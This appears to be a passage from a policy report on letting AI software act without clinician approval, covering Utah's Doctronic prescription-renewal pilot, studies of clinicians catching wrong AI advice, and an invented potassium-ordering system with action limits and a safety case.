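A pilot in Utah lets a chatbot run by Doctronic, a health technology company, renew residents' prescriptions for $4 each. Prescribing normally requires a license, so the state used its regulatory sandbox, a program in which officials suspend particular rules for a company while it tests a product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the state and the company signed it in October 2025. The agreement ran for 12 months and allowed one extension of up to a year.

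The software may renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. It may renew about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It may not renew controlled substances (drugs that the law restricts because people may misuse them), injections or short courses of antibiotics.

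The signed protocol takes each request through these steps:

1. The patient creates an account, and an outside company verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose, and turns the request away if it cannot match them to the patient.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for anything more recent. If it finds a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a doctor.
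4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and any blood tests that the patient should have had.
5. The software applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or refers the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and send it back to one of Doctronic's doctors. The company also promised that a second language model would review every conversation for mistakes.

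Doctors check less as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

On Liu and Liu's scale, phase one is human-confirmed execution (A2). The software reaches bounded delegated action (A3) only in phase two, when patients can collect a drug before any doctor has looked at the request.

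Later accounts of the phases differ. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, doctors will check only 10% of cases in phase two. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) applies the limits of 250 and 1,000 to each group of medicines and counts requests instead of patients. The signed agreement supports neither version, but it lets the state amend the protocol in writing, so the rules may have changed since.

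Officials require the pilot to show consistent safety in phase one, as well as reach 250 patients, before it moves on. Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to the July Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). However, seven months after the launch, co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still in the loop.

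### What the first months of data show

In May the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. According to TechTarget, it escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommendations. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

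For every 100 cases, this means:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| The software recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | About 66 |
| Only the second doctor agreed | About 4 |
| Neither doctor agreed | About 2 |
| The software escalated, appropriately | About 19 |
| The software escalated, too cautiously | About 9 |

All of these reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and in phase one a doctor approved every renewal before the pharmacy received it. The data therefore show how often the company's doctors agreed with its software, but do not test the software acting unsupervised.

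The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor. A second doctor reviewed a recommended renewal only if the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 66 cases that the first had approved, they would probably have questioned some of them.

The State of Utah made a fairer comparison in slides for its medical board. The reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests that its recommendations fell within the normal range of medical opinion. But if doctors disagree with each other in about 9% of cases, their rate of agreement with the AI cannot show whether it makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of cases or 3%. Someone has to examine the disagreements one by one to find that out.

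The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, records that Doctronic examined the reported cases and graded them from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". It also records that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. This is welcome but weak evidence, since a doctor stood between the software and every patient. An outside team that tried to break the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most of the measurements for later phases.

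Nonalgorithmic cites more recent data on the pilot, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Patients may have abandoned many of the others, and the software may have rejected or escalated some. The 72% in the earlier results evidently does not describe everyone who asks for a renewal.

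In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both doctors disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If those 13 came from the 600 or fewer completed requests, the rate was at least 2%. In phase one, a doctor could stop such a renewal before the patient got the drug. In phase three, doctors would review at most 10% of renewals, so they would expect to find only one of the 13, and only after the pharmacy had received it.

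In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticized the limited evidence from before the launch and the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The state began an independent evaluation only later, and in the autumn ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the company's figures for the state.

### Missing medical records

The reviewing doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out a dangerous blood result, the AI and both doctors could agree on an unsafe renewal, and the case would count as a success.

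Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have supplied, but not why a doctor prescribed them or what has happened to the patient since. A full health record could add information such as kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy and notes from a hospital stay, according to a May memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). A hospital doctor may have stopped a drug last week while the prescription still looks active in the pharmacy data. The chatbot can ask about this, but patients do not always know or remember.

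The software refers difficult cases to a doctor, but this does not solve the problem. As Jaiswal and colleagues write in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic).

The Office argues that ordinary renewals are often based on no better information. Busy clinics let a covering doctor approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew drugs without ever having seen the patient's earlier records, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill using only the pharmacy's own file. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Strictly requiring records might exclude the people who need the service most.

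The memo also describes the weakness of this argument. A pharmacist talks to the patient and may remember them, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Old records also matter most in long-term treatment, because the question is usually whether something has changed since the last visit. The Office nevertheless recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, but patients could refuse both and still get a renewal.

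One of the Office's reasons was that the drug list already excluded medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring, but its own proposals make that hard to accept. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can lower potassium, it wanted a recent blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at about day 90. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, it wanted questions about bleeding before each refill, current laboratory results and regular doctor's visits. It also proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The state later reported that it had removed one drug and clarified the process for others.

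These changes came after launch, although clinical experts had already reviewed the list and removed some drugs. Bounded autonomy depends on such a list being right, because the software would have applied the earlier version in the same way.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of April 20, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and check for side effects and new interactions. Without this review, they said, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

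The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that practicing medical specialists had vetted the plan and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also invited the board to review the data with them.

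That answer is reasonable for phase one, but the board mainly feared what would happen when doctors stopped reviewing each renewal. The state left that question open, and phase one's results can't settle it.

The board also compares the software with a careful doctor's renewal, while the Office compares it with renewals as they often happen. Both descriptions can be accurate. If the usual alternative is a hurried approval from a queue, the chatbot's questions about side effects may be an improvement. If the alternative is a visit, the patient loses time with a doctor. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's history has changed after six months. The Stanford critique adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for preventive care. Agreement rates don't measure how many patients skip those visits, but a trial could.

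Oversight of the pilot is also in dispute. The Associated Press reported in July that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, was in charge of it. Utah's slides for the medical board describe a separate advisory group that includes clinicians, and the Office has formed a joint working group with the medical board. These arrangements give doctors more influence than they had at the launch. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

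### More pilots in Utah

Utah kept adding pilots while the dispute went on. In September, Nolla Health started one in which software issues first-time prescriptions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults in Utah can use Nolla's app to get topical acne treatments. The app does not offer tablets or treat severe acne. It analyzes pictures of the face and the patient's answers, then chooses from treatments the company has approved in advance.

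Nolla's pilot also has three stages. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software issues prescriptions by itself, and a doctor reviews them afterwards, every day. In the third stage, doctors review a sample each week. The pilot runs until October 5, 2027. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. This is again a company's own figure, and it measures only agreement.

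When software prescribes alone, the danger depends more on the drug, and on how soon someone would notice a mistake, than on whether the prescription is new or a renewal. With a first prescription, no clinician has ever decided that the patient should have the drug, but the worst likely outcome of a wrong acne cream is still much milder than that of a wrongly renewed blood thinner.

The state approved two more pilots, which had not begun by October 8. August AI, a health companion app, will authorize routine refills. Expect Fitness will design exercise and care plans for women who need physical therapy for the pelvic floor, the muscles that support the bladder and womb.

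Utah has also tightened its vetting, as Stevens (2026) reported in October in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Under the rules in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, outside evaluators will examine the clinical and technical side of new proposals. Doctronic's first version did not have this outside check. A company may suggest its own safety benchmarks, but the Office and the agency that regulates the profession must approve them before anyone signs an agreement.

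### ADVOCATE, a federal program for heart disease

The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research, runs a more ambitious program called ADVOCATE to build AI agents that help manage heart and blood vessel disease. ARPA-H made its awards in September 2026, so the program has no clinical results yet.

The program has three technical areas: the agent that deals with patients, a monitor that supervises it, and the introduction of the system into hospitals and clinics. An outside evaluator will assess the work, and the program sets a 24-month deadline for a submission to the FDA.

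Utah waived state rules so that a company could start treating patients and gather data as it went, and arranged independent evaluation only later. ADVOCATE, by contrast, has planned for an evaluator and a federal submission from the beginning. It has also made the monitor a separate project, so people other than the builders of the patient-facing agent are thinking about how the agent might fail.

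Managing heart disease is also a harder task than Doctronic's, which can only continue an existing drug at the same dose. The software would have to follow patients over time and respond to the effects of earlier treatment.

### Orders inside hospitals

No hospital appears to have published an account of AI software that responds to an alert by placing a treatment order without a clinician's approval. Some hospitals may use such software without publishing anything, but others can't learn from their results. The Utah pilots serve people at home, and the image-reading systems issue reports or referrals and leave treatment to clinicians.

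Hospitals have two older practices that are close to letting software act alone. In one, reflex testing, a laboratory's computer adds another test on the same blood sample when a result is abnormal, under a policy that doctors approved in advance. For example, an abnormal thyroid result may trigger a second thyroid test. The rule is fixed, and a mistake usually results in an unnecessary test.

Many hospitals also let nurses replace potassium under a standing protocol. A doctor authorizes the protocol beforehand, and the nurse gives the dose it specifies for the patient's blood test result. The nurse can see that the patient is vomiting, or ask a doctor about failing kidneys, before deciding whether to give the dose.

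The invented potassium system, which is not clinical advice, would act on a result automatically, as reflex testing does, and order the drug used in the nurses' protocol. A nurse would still give the tablet and might notice a problem, but would no longer decide whether to start treatment, because the order would already be placed. The repeat test resembles tests that laboratories already order automatically, though it needs a new blood sample. Automatically ordering the dose has no published precedent in a hospital.

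## Deciding which alerts the system may act on

A hospital has to decide for itself which orders software may place without approval, because there is no published precedent. The decision depends first on how much protection approving each action gives, and clinicians and researchers disagree about that.

### The dispute over approval

People who want to keep approval say it lets a clinician catch a mistake before it reaches the patient and keeps somebody answerable for the treatment. Pan and colleagues argue that an AI output cannot by itself commit a patient to treatment, so a physician must interpret it, accept or reject it, and sign. They would make the hospital responsible for testing and monitoring the software and the developer responsible for its design, so that the physician is not blamed for every failure. When Utah's renewal pilot began, John Whyte, chief executive of the American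 Medical Association, warned that removing physicians from medication decisions would put patients at risk and weaken accountability, according to Penultimate's *who is responsible when the software acts*.

Critics reply that a signature protects the patient only if the signer has looked at the order. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research showing that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system. The same paper describes a medical center where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were found clinically insignificant on later review. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that dismissing false alarms can become a habit, and that clinicians then miss true ones too.

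Override rates are weaker evidence than they look. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate, or because the patient is a known exception. The rates also vary by specialty. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 37% of alerts about painkillers that did not suit a patient's genes, with rates of 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. Override rates are also weak evidence of how often doctors approve orders by reflex, because a doctor who overrides a warning is rejecting the software's advice rather than accepting it, even if both take only a quick click to get to the next task.

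The critics also complain of delay, because an order that needs approval waits until somebody is free. In *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026) warn that tools that leave clinicians to carry out every step may add to their workload. Delegation would not remove all of that work. The clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* expected to hand over tasks but keep the responsibility, and thought that supervising the software could also become a burden.

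### How often clinicians catch wrong advice

In recent experiments, clinicians rejected wrong AI advice from about a third to more than 90% of the time, depending mostly on how obvious the error was.

The most encouraging result comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), which tested 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of two treatments before seeing the AI's recommendation. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe ones, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. But they were not under time pressure, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the unsafe doses were extreme, which may have inflated the rate.

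Plausible errors are harder to catch. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). The rate was 8 of 23 (35%) when the physician thought a source supported the AI and 23 of 25 (92%) when the physician thought none did. Supportive sources were not assigned at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the result casts doubt on showing the software's reasons, a common remedy for blind approval.

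Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether clinicians notice when an AI is breaking down. They asked 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong at the end, that 58% is also the share of its wrong advice that participants rejected by then. Only 12.5% of participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

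Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a step meant to keep them thinking for themselves. It did not help overall. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but they abandoned some correct ones after seeing the AI's. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found a related weakness in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. Physicians struggled to learn that an AI had misclassified their fictitious patients, even after seeing how those patients responded to treatment.

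Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists wrong suggestions about some mammograms. Accuracy on those images fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Clinicians who approve an AI's actions would miss some of its errors even if it did not influence their judgment. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors diagnosed difficult simulated patients. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56% of cases if they could see the suggestion and 39% if they could not. The difference may be due to chance, and one author works for the AI's manufacturer. But the 39%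 suggests that doctors and software often make mistakes on the same cases.

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test to approving orders. Two junior pharmacists checked 213 outpatient prescriptions, of which 62 were inappropriate. They caught 34 of the 62 (55%) unaided and 61 (98%) with alerts from a language model, and the average check took 1.12 minutes with alerts instead of 2.33. A hospital could therefore use such alerts to improve approval instead of abolishing it, provided the model that checks orders makes different mistakes from the one that writes them. However, none of the 213 prescriptions contained a significant drug interaction or a confirmed contraindication, which are among the errors that matter most with potassium.

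Participants in all of these studies had far more errors to find than a good system would make. A third of the recommendations in the intensive care simulation were unsafe. A clinician who has approved 99 correct orders in a row has much less reason to examine the next one.

### What approval prevents and what it costs

Suppose the hypothetical potassium system places 60 orders a day, or 1,000 in about 17 days (this example is not clinical advice). At the accepted error rate of 1%, ten of those orders are inappropriate. Requiring approval prevents three of them if reviewers catch 30%, or eight if they catch 80%. In both cases, the 990 appropriate orders also wait for a signature.

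| Inappropriate orders per 1,000 | Share caught by approval | Prevented | Reach the patient | Appropriate orders delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (accepted rate, 1%) | 30% | 3 | 7 | 990 |
| 10 (accepted rate, 1%) | 80% | 8 | 2 | 990 |
| 30 (unacceptable rate, 3%) | 30% | 9 | 21 | 970 |
| 30 (unacceptable rate, 3%) | 80% | 24 | 6 | 970 |

When clinicians read each order carefully before approving it, even a system at the unacceptable rate lets only six bad orders through, compared with ten from a system at the accepted rate with no approval. A hospital whose clinicians read the orders this carefully would therefore lose a lot of protection by removing the approval step.

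Requiring approval also blocks some good orders. The physicians in the sepsis simulation stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. At that rate, physicians would stop 287 of the 990 appropriate potassium orders, although the true figure should be much lower because doctors disagree less about potassium than about sepsis. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who rejected the AI's advice reached the right diagnosis in only 33 of 104 cases.

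Besides counting errors, a hospital needs to know how bad each one is, whether staff can undo it, and what harm the delay does. Nine of the ten inappropriate orders might each be an extra dose for someone a doctor had already treated. Catching the tenth would matter more than catching those nine if it went to a patient whose kidneys cannot clear potassium, because the patient's potassium level could rise until it disturbs the heart.

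In this example, the better arguments for delegation are that the system would place orders that busy doctors never get round to, and that it would save staff time. At the pharmacists' unaided pace of 2.33 minutes each, checking 60 orders a day would take about two hours and 20 minutes. Avoiding delay is a weak argument because many patients with low potassium never have a problem from it, according to Worcestershire Acute Hospitals Trust's *Guideline for the Management of Hypokalaemia in Adults* (2026). Waiting an hour for a signature will therefore rarely hurt anyone with a mildly low result.

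### Choosing suitable actions

Hospitals can judge each possible action by the severity of an error, its reversibility, time pressure, the reliability of the trigger, and whether a repeat measurement would reveal the mistake. Pan and colleagues' scheme for deciding how closely a physician should check an AI output uses the first three, along with uncertainty and the risk that bias will distort the recommendation. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also includes reversibility and the clinical impact of failure. Adding the criteria up into a score would be a mistake, because a good result on one could then cancel a bad result on another.

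Severity means the harm from the worst plausible error, because an average hides the harm to a patient with failing kidneys. Reversibility depends on the staff as well as the drug. A doctor can cancel a potassium order until the nurse gives the dose, but after that someone has to notice the patient's rising potassium level and treat it. In their paper on long-running agents, Liu and Liu propose that the safety case list the reviewers and specify how quickly they must respond. A hospital that can rescue a patient during the day but not at night might let the software act only during the day.

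Time pressure can be a reason for or against letting a system act without approval. A defibrillator has to act alone because no person could respond in time. But Pan and colleagues treat urgency as a reason for closer human control, since there is little time to correct a mistake. Both positions make sense if the hospital compares the harm of waiting for a clinician with the harm of acting wrongly before one arrives.

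A reliable trigger has to be true and point to one action. Many existing alerts don't meet the first condition. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert for emergency department staff that also went off when an outpatient clinician opened the record. A clinician can dismiss such a message with a wasted click, but software that acted on it would place an order. Before letting software act on an existing alert, a hospital should look at how clinicians respond to it. The alert is a good candidate if they nearly always place the same order without changing it. If they often override the alert, the hospital needs to find out why.

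Finally, a repeat measurement should show the error while staff can still do something about it. A second potassium test will show if the level is too high or still too low, but not if a patient whose second result is normal never needed the dose.

### The automation scope of practice

An automation scope of practice sets out what software may do, just as a scope of practice does for a nurse or pharmacist. Pan and colleagues propose that a hospital break a workflow into separate tasks and give each one a provisional tier. The hospital would then check whether severity, urgency, uncertainty or possible bias calls for closer review, and record who may act, who must supervise and when to escalate.

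| Tier | What the AI may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: nondelegable | Provide information or options only | Final diagnosis, chemotherapy dosing, treatment selection |
| 1: assistive | Draft or summarize for a clinician to check | Clinical notes, summaries of past test results |
| 2: supervised analytic | Suggest or flag, with a clinician accepting or rejecting | Possible diagnoses, drug interactions, kidney-related dose concerns |
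| 3: conditionally delegated | Start predefined steps within written rules | Follow-up scheduling, monitoring reminders, low-risk triage |

A task moves to a more restrictive tier if the patient becomes unstable or some of the data are missing. Liu and Liu adapt the document to record permissions and operating conditions alongside their clinical autonomy gradient.

The invented system's repeat test fits tier 3, but its dose could count as treatment selection, which belongs to tier 0. The hospital could argue that its doctors selected the treatment when they wrote the rules and that the software only applies them, but this is convincing only if the rules leave almost nothing to judgment.

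### Action limits for the potassium system

Jia and colleagues would let AI act alone only on cases that meet defined criteria, so the limits must describe the patient as well as the order. An execution gate would enforce the following limits, which are invented, like the rest of the example, and are not clinical advice.

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Included patients | Adults on general medical and surgical wards who weigh at least 50 kg, can swallow, and will stay at least another 24 hours |
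| Excluded patients | Anyone with dialysis, intravenous feeding, diabetic ketoacidosis, adrenal insufficiency, major burns, muscle breakdown, significant heart disease, an abnormal heart tracing or symptoms of low potassium |
| Potassium result | 3.0 to 3.4 mmol/L, from a sample less than 4 hours old, with no laboratory warning about quality and no fall of more than 1.0 since the last result |
| Kidney function | Estimated filtration rate of at least 60 mL/min from the same sample, with creatinine no more than 20% above the previous result |
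| Magnesium | Normal within the last 24 hours |
| Interacting drugs | No other potassium supplement, potassium-sparing diuretic, ACE inhibitor or similar drug, digoxin, or drug that prolongs the QT interval |
| Dose cap | One oral dose of 24 mmol, never intravenous |
| Frequency | One order in 24 hours and two per hospital stay, with no new order until the repeat result is back |
| Expiry | The order lapses if the nurse has not given the dose within 4 hours |
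| Repeat test | Between 6 and 24 hours after the dose |
| Escalation | Urgent call to a doctor for any result below 3.0 or above 5.3; message to a doctor if a check fails, data are missing, the repeat test is late, or potassium is still below 3.5 after two doses |

The 60 eligible alerts a day are the ones left after these exclusions.

Three published documents can be used to check the values. The Worcestershire guideline is for clinicians on general wards in England. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Nurse-Managed Electrolyte Protocol* (2024) and Augusta University's *Adult Critical and Intermediate Care Electrolyte Replacement Protocol* (2015, last revised 2022) let American nurses order potassium, mostly in intensive care. For potassium, 1 mEq equals 1 mmol.

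| | Invented system | Worcestershire Acute Hospitals Trust | Vanderbilt University Medical Center | Augusta University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral potassium for a result of 3.2 | 24 mmol | 48 mmol over a day | 60 mmol | 80 mmol in two doses |
| Kidney limit | Filtration rate of at least 60 | Caution, no figure | Filtration rate of at least 20 | Creatinine no higher than 2 mg/dL, and adequate urine output |
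| Repeat test | 6 to 24 hours after the dose | Daily until normal | Next morning | 2 hours after the last dose |
| When treatment fails | Message after two doses | Senior advice if potassium stays low | Call after two doses | Call after two rounds in 24 hours |

The range of 3.0 to 3.4 matches the Worcestershire definition of mildly low potassium. The documents disagree on the dose, recommending from 48 to 80 mmol for the same result. The invented system orders half the lowest recommended amount. This limits the harm from a wrong order, but many patients' potassium will still be low at the repeat test, and doctors will have to finish the treatment. If that happens too often, the system will save staff very little work.

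The kidney limit is much stricter than Vanderbilt's because a ward nurse cannot watch a patient as closely as an intensive care nurse can. It will exclude many older patients. Neither American protocol sets a maximum age for the potassium result or covers doubtful samples, presumably because a nurse can spot these problems. Software needs rules for both. Red cells that burst in the tube release potassium, so a damaged sample that reads 3.2 may come from a patient whose true level is below 3.0 and who needs a doctor.

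When a patient's medication rules out an automatic potassium order, the right response depends on the drug. ACE inhibitors and potassium-sparing diuretics can make potassium build up, so a replacement dose could raise it too far. Low potassium makes digoxin more toxic and can cause a fatal heart rhythm. The software should not order potassium for a patient taking digoxin, but it must alert a doctor promptly so that the exclusion doesn't leave the patients at greatest risk without a response.

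The invented system differs most from the American protocols in how treatment begins. At both hospitals, nurses may place the individual orders only after a prescriber has ordered the protocol for that patient. The invented system has no such step. A cautious hospital could add one, so that a doctor who knows the patient decides once per stay whether the software may act. This would catch some of what is missing from the record, such as undocumented heart disease, and would require one decision per patient instead of one per dose.

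### Why a sepsis alert is a poor candidate

The case for acting fast is strongest for sepsis, because it kills about a fifth of the people who develop it. But an alert that predicts sepsis fails most of the other criteria.

False alarms are the first difficulty. A hypothetical alert monitors 1,000 ward patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. It detects 80% of the patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The alert goes off for 40 patients with sepsis and 95 without it, so about 70% of the alarms are false. Software that started treatment after every alarm would treat more than twice as many people without sepsis as with it.

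Even when an alarm is true, the safe response can differ between patients. They may need antibiotics, intravenous fluid, drugs that raise blood pressure, or surgery to remove the source of infection. Festor and colleagues note that the best doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for each patient are still unknown. One of the unsafe recommendations in their study was a large increase in blood-pressure drugs for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. No written dose cap would be right for both that patient and one whose blood pressure was collapsing.

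Mistakes would also be hard to reverse or detect. Fluid given into a vein is difficult to remove, and no quick test shows that an antibiotic was unnecessary. If the patient improves, the treatment may have worked, or the patient may never have had sepsis.

The hospital could still let the software order repeat observations and a blood test and call a doctor to the bedside, while the doctor decides on treatment. A false alarm would then mean an unnecessary blood test and take a few minutes of the doctor's time. But with 95 false alarms in every 135, doctors may soon stop hurrying to respond.

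## Writing the safety case

After a hospital has chosen an action and written limits for it, it still has to explain why anyone should believe the system is safe. In aviation, rail and nuclear power, engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The FDA has also requested safety cases from infusion pump manufacturers, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

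Writing the argument down is useful in itself because it exposes assumptions everyone had taken for granted. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, on this point. For example, a project team might assume that nurses always take repeat blood samples on time, then look for evidence and find that nobody has ever counted how often they do.

### From the top claim to the evidence

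The table shows the parts of a safety case for the potassium system, which is invented and is not clinical advice.

| Part | What it contains | In the potassium case |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | What is safe, and where | On this hospital's adult general wards, the system is acceptably safe when it orders one oral potassium dose and a repeat test without per-action approval |
| Context | The facts that fix the claim's meaning | The action limits, the wards and their staffing, and an accepted rate of inappropriate orders of 1% |
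| Sub-claims | Smaller claims that someone can test | The four claims below |
| Argument | Why the sub-claims are enough | To cause serious harm, a wrong order must get past the limits, the software's checks and the staff |
| Evidence | Support for a sub-claim | Test results, audits, records of past patients |
| Assumptions | What the argument relies on without proving | The laboratory flags most damaged samples |
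| Residual risk | The harm that remains possible with every control in place | A mislabelled tube may pass every check |

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Each claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, with the main claim at the top. A parallelogram below a claim holds the "strategy", which explains how the sub-claims support that claim. The branches end in circles that hold the evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications sit beside the claims they affect. A small diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

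The potassium system's top claim rests on four sub-claims:

1. The action limits are sound, so an order that meets them is very unlikely to seriously harm a patient whose record is correct.
2. The software keeps to the limits, and no more than 1% of its orders are inappropriate.
3. When an order is inappropriate, staff find out and correct it before it causes serious harm.
4. If any of this stops being true, the hospital will notice and withdraw the system's permission to act.

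A comparison with published potassium protocols supports the first sub-claim, and kidney specialists and pharmacists could also review the limits. The second needs results from shadow mode and then from a trial. The third depends on how quickly ward staff respond to an abnormal repeat test, which may differ between day and night. The fourth needs rehearsals in which someone creates a fault to test whether the alarm goes off. Until that work is done, three of the four sub-claims would carry the diamond that marks a claim as undeveloped.

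### The NHS standards

In England, two standards already require much of this for health software. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to argue that their software is safe as designed, and DCB0160 requires the hospitals and other care organizations that use the software to argue that it is safe where they use it. A hospital that built the potassium system itself would have to make both arguments.

DCB0129 requires a manufacturer to appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in risk management who oversees the safety work. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the evidence of compliance is a clinical risk management plan, a clinical safety case report and a hazard log.

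The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018, and NHS England began reviewing them in December 2024. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* summarizes 11 focus groups from the first half of 2025. All of the groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory and identified AI governance as a gap. They also wanted stronger monitoring after a product goes into use. A public consultation closed on September 11, 2026, and NHS England plans to publish a response with its proposed approach to the revision. Until the standards are revised, a hospital writing a safety case for software that acts alone has to follow the 2018 versions, which NHS England considers inadequate for AI.

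### A hazard log for the potassium system

The hazard log supplies much of the evidence for the sub-claims. A full log would also include scores for each harm's likelihood and severity, before and after the controls.

| Hazard | Cause | Control | Evidence | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged blood sample | Burst red cells release potassium, so a true level below 3.0 reads as 3.2 | The gate rejects results with a laboratory quality warning; repeat test | Laboratory audit of missed damage; past results run through the gate | Slight damage goes unflagged, and no doctor is called until the repeat test |
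| Wrong patient | Someone labels a tube with another patient's name | The gate blocks a fall in potassium of more than 1.0 since the last result | Hospital records of labelling errors; tests with swapped results | A smaller difference passes, and a patient with normal potassium gets a dose |
| Undetected kidney failure | The kidneys begin to fail after the sample, or too recently for the blood test to show it | Kidney limits; one dose of 24 mmol; repeat test | Review of past patients whose kidneys failed within a day of passing the limits | One dose goes to a patient who clears potassium slowly |
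| Duplicate order | A doctor orders potassium at about the same time | The gate checks for other potassium orders immediately before it releases the dose | Tests with simultaneous orders; comparison with doctors' orders in shadow mode | The doctor orders a second dose after the software's order |
| Missed repeat test | The patient is off the ward or refuses, or the laboratory loses the sample | Message to a doctor when the test is late; no new order until the result is back | Share of past repeat tests done on time; response times to messages | Nobody reads the message, and the potassium level stays unknown |

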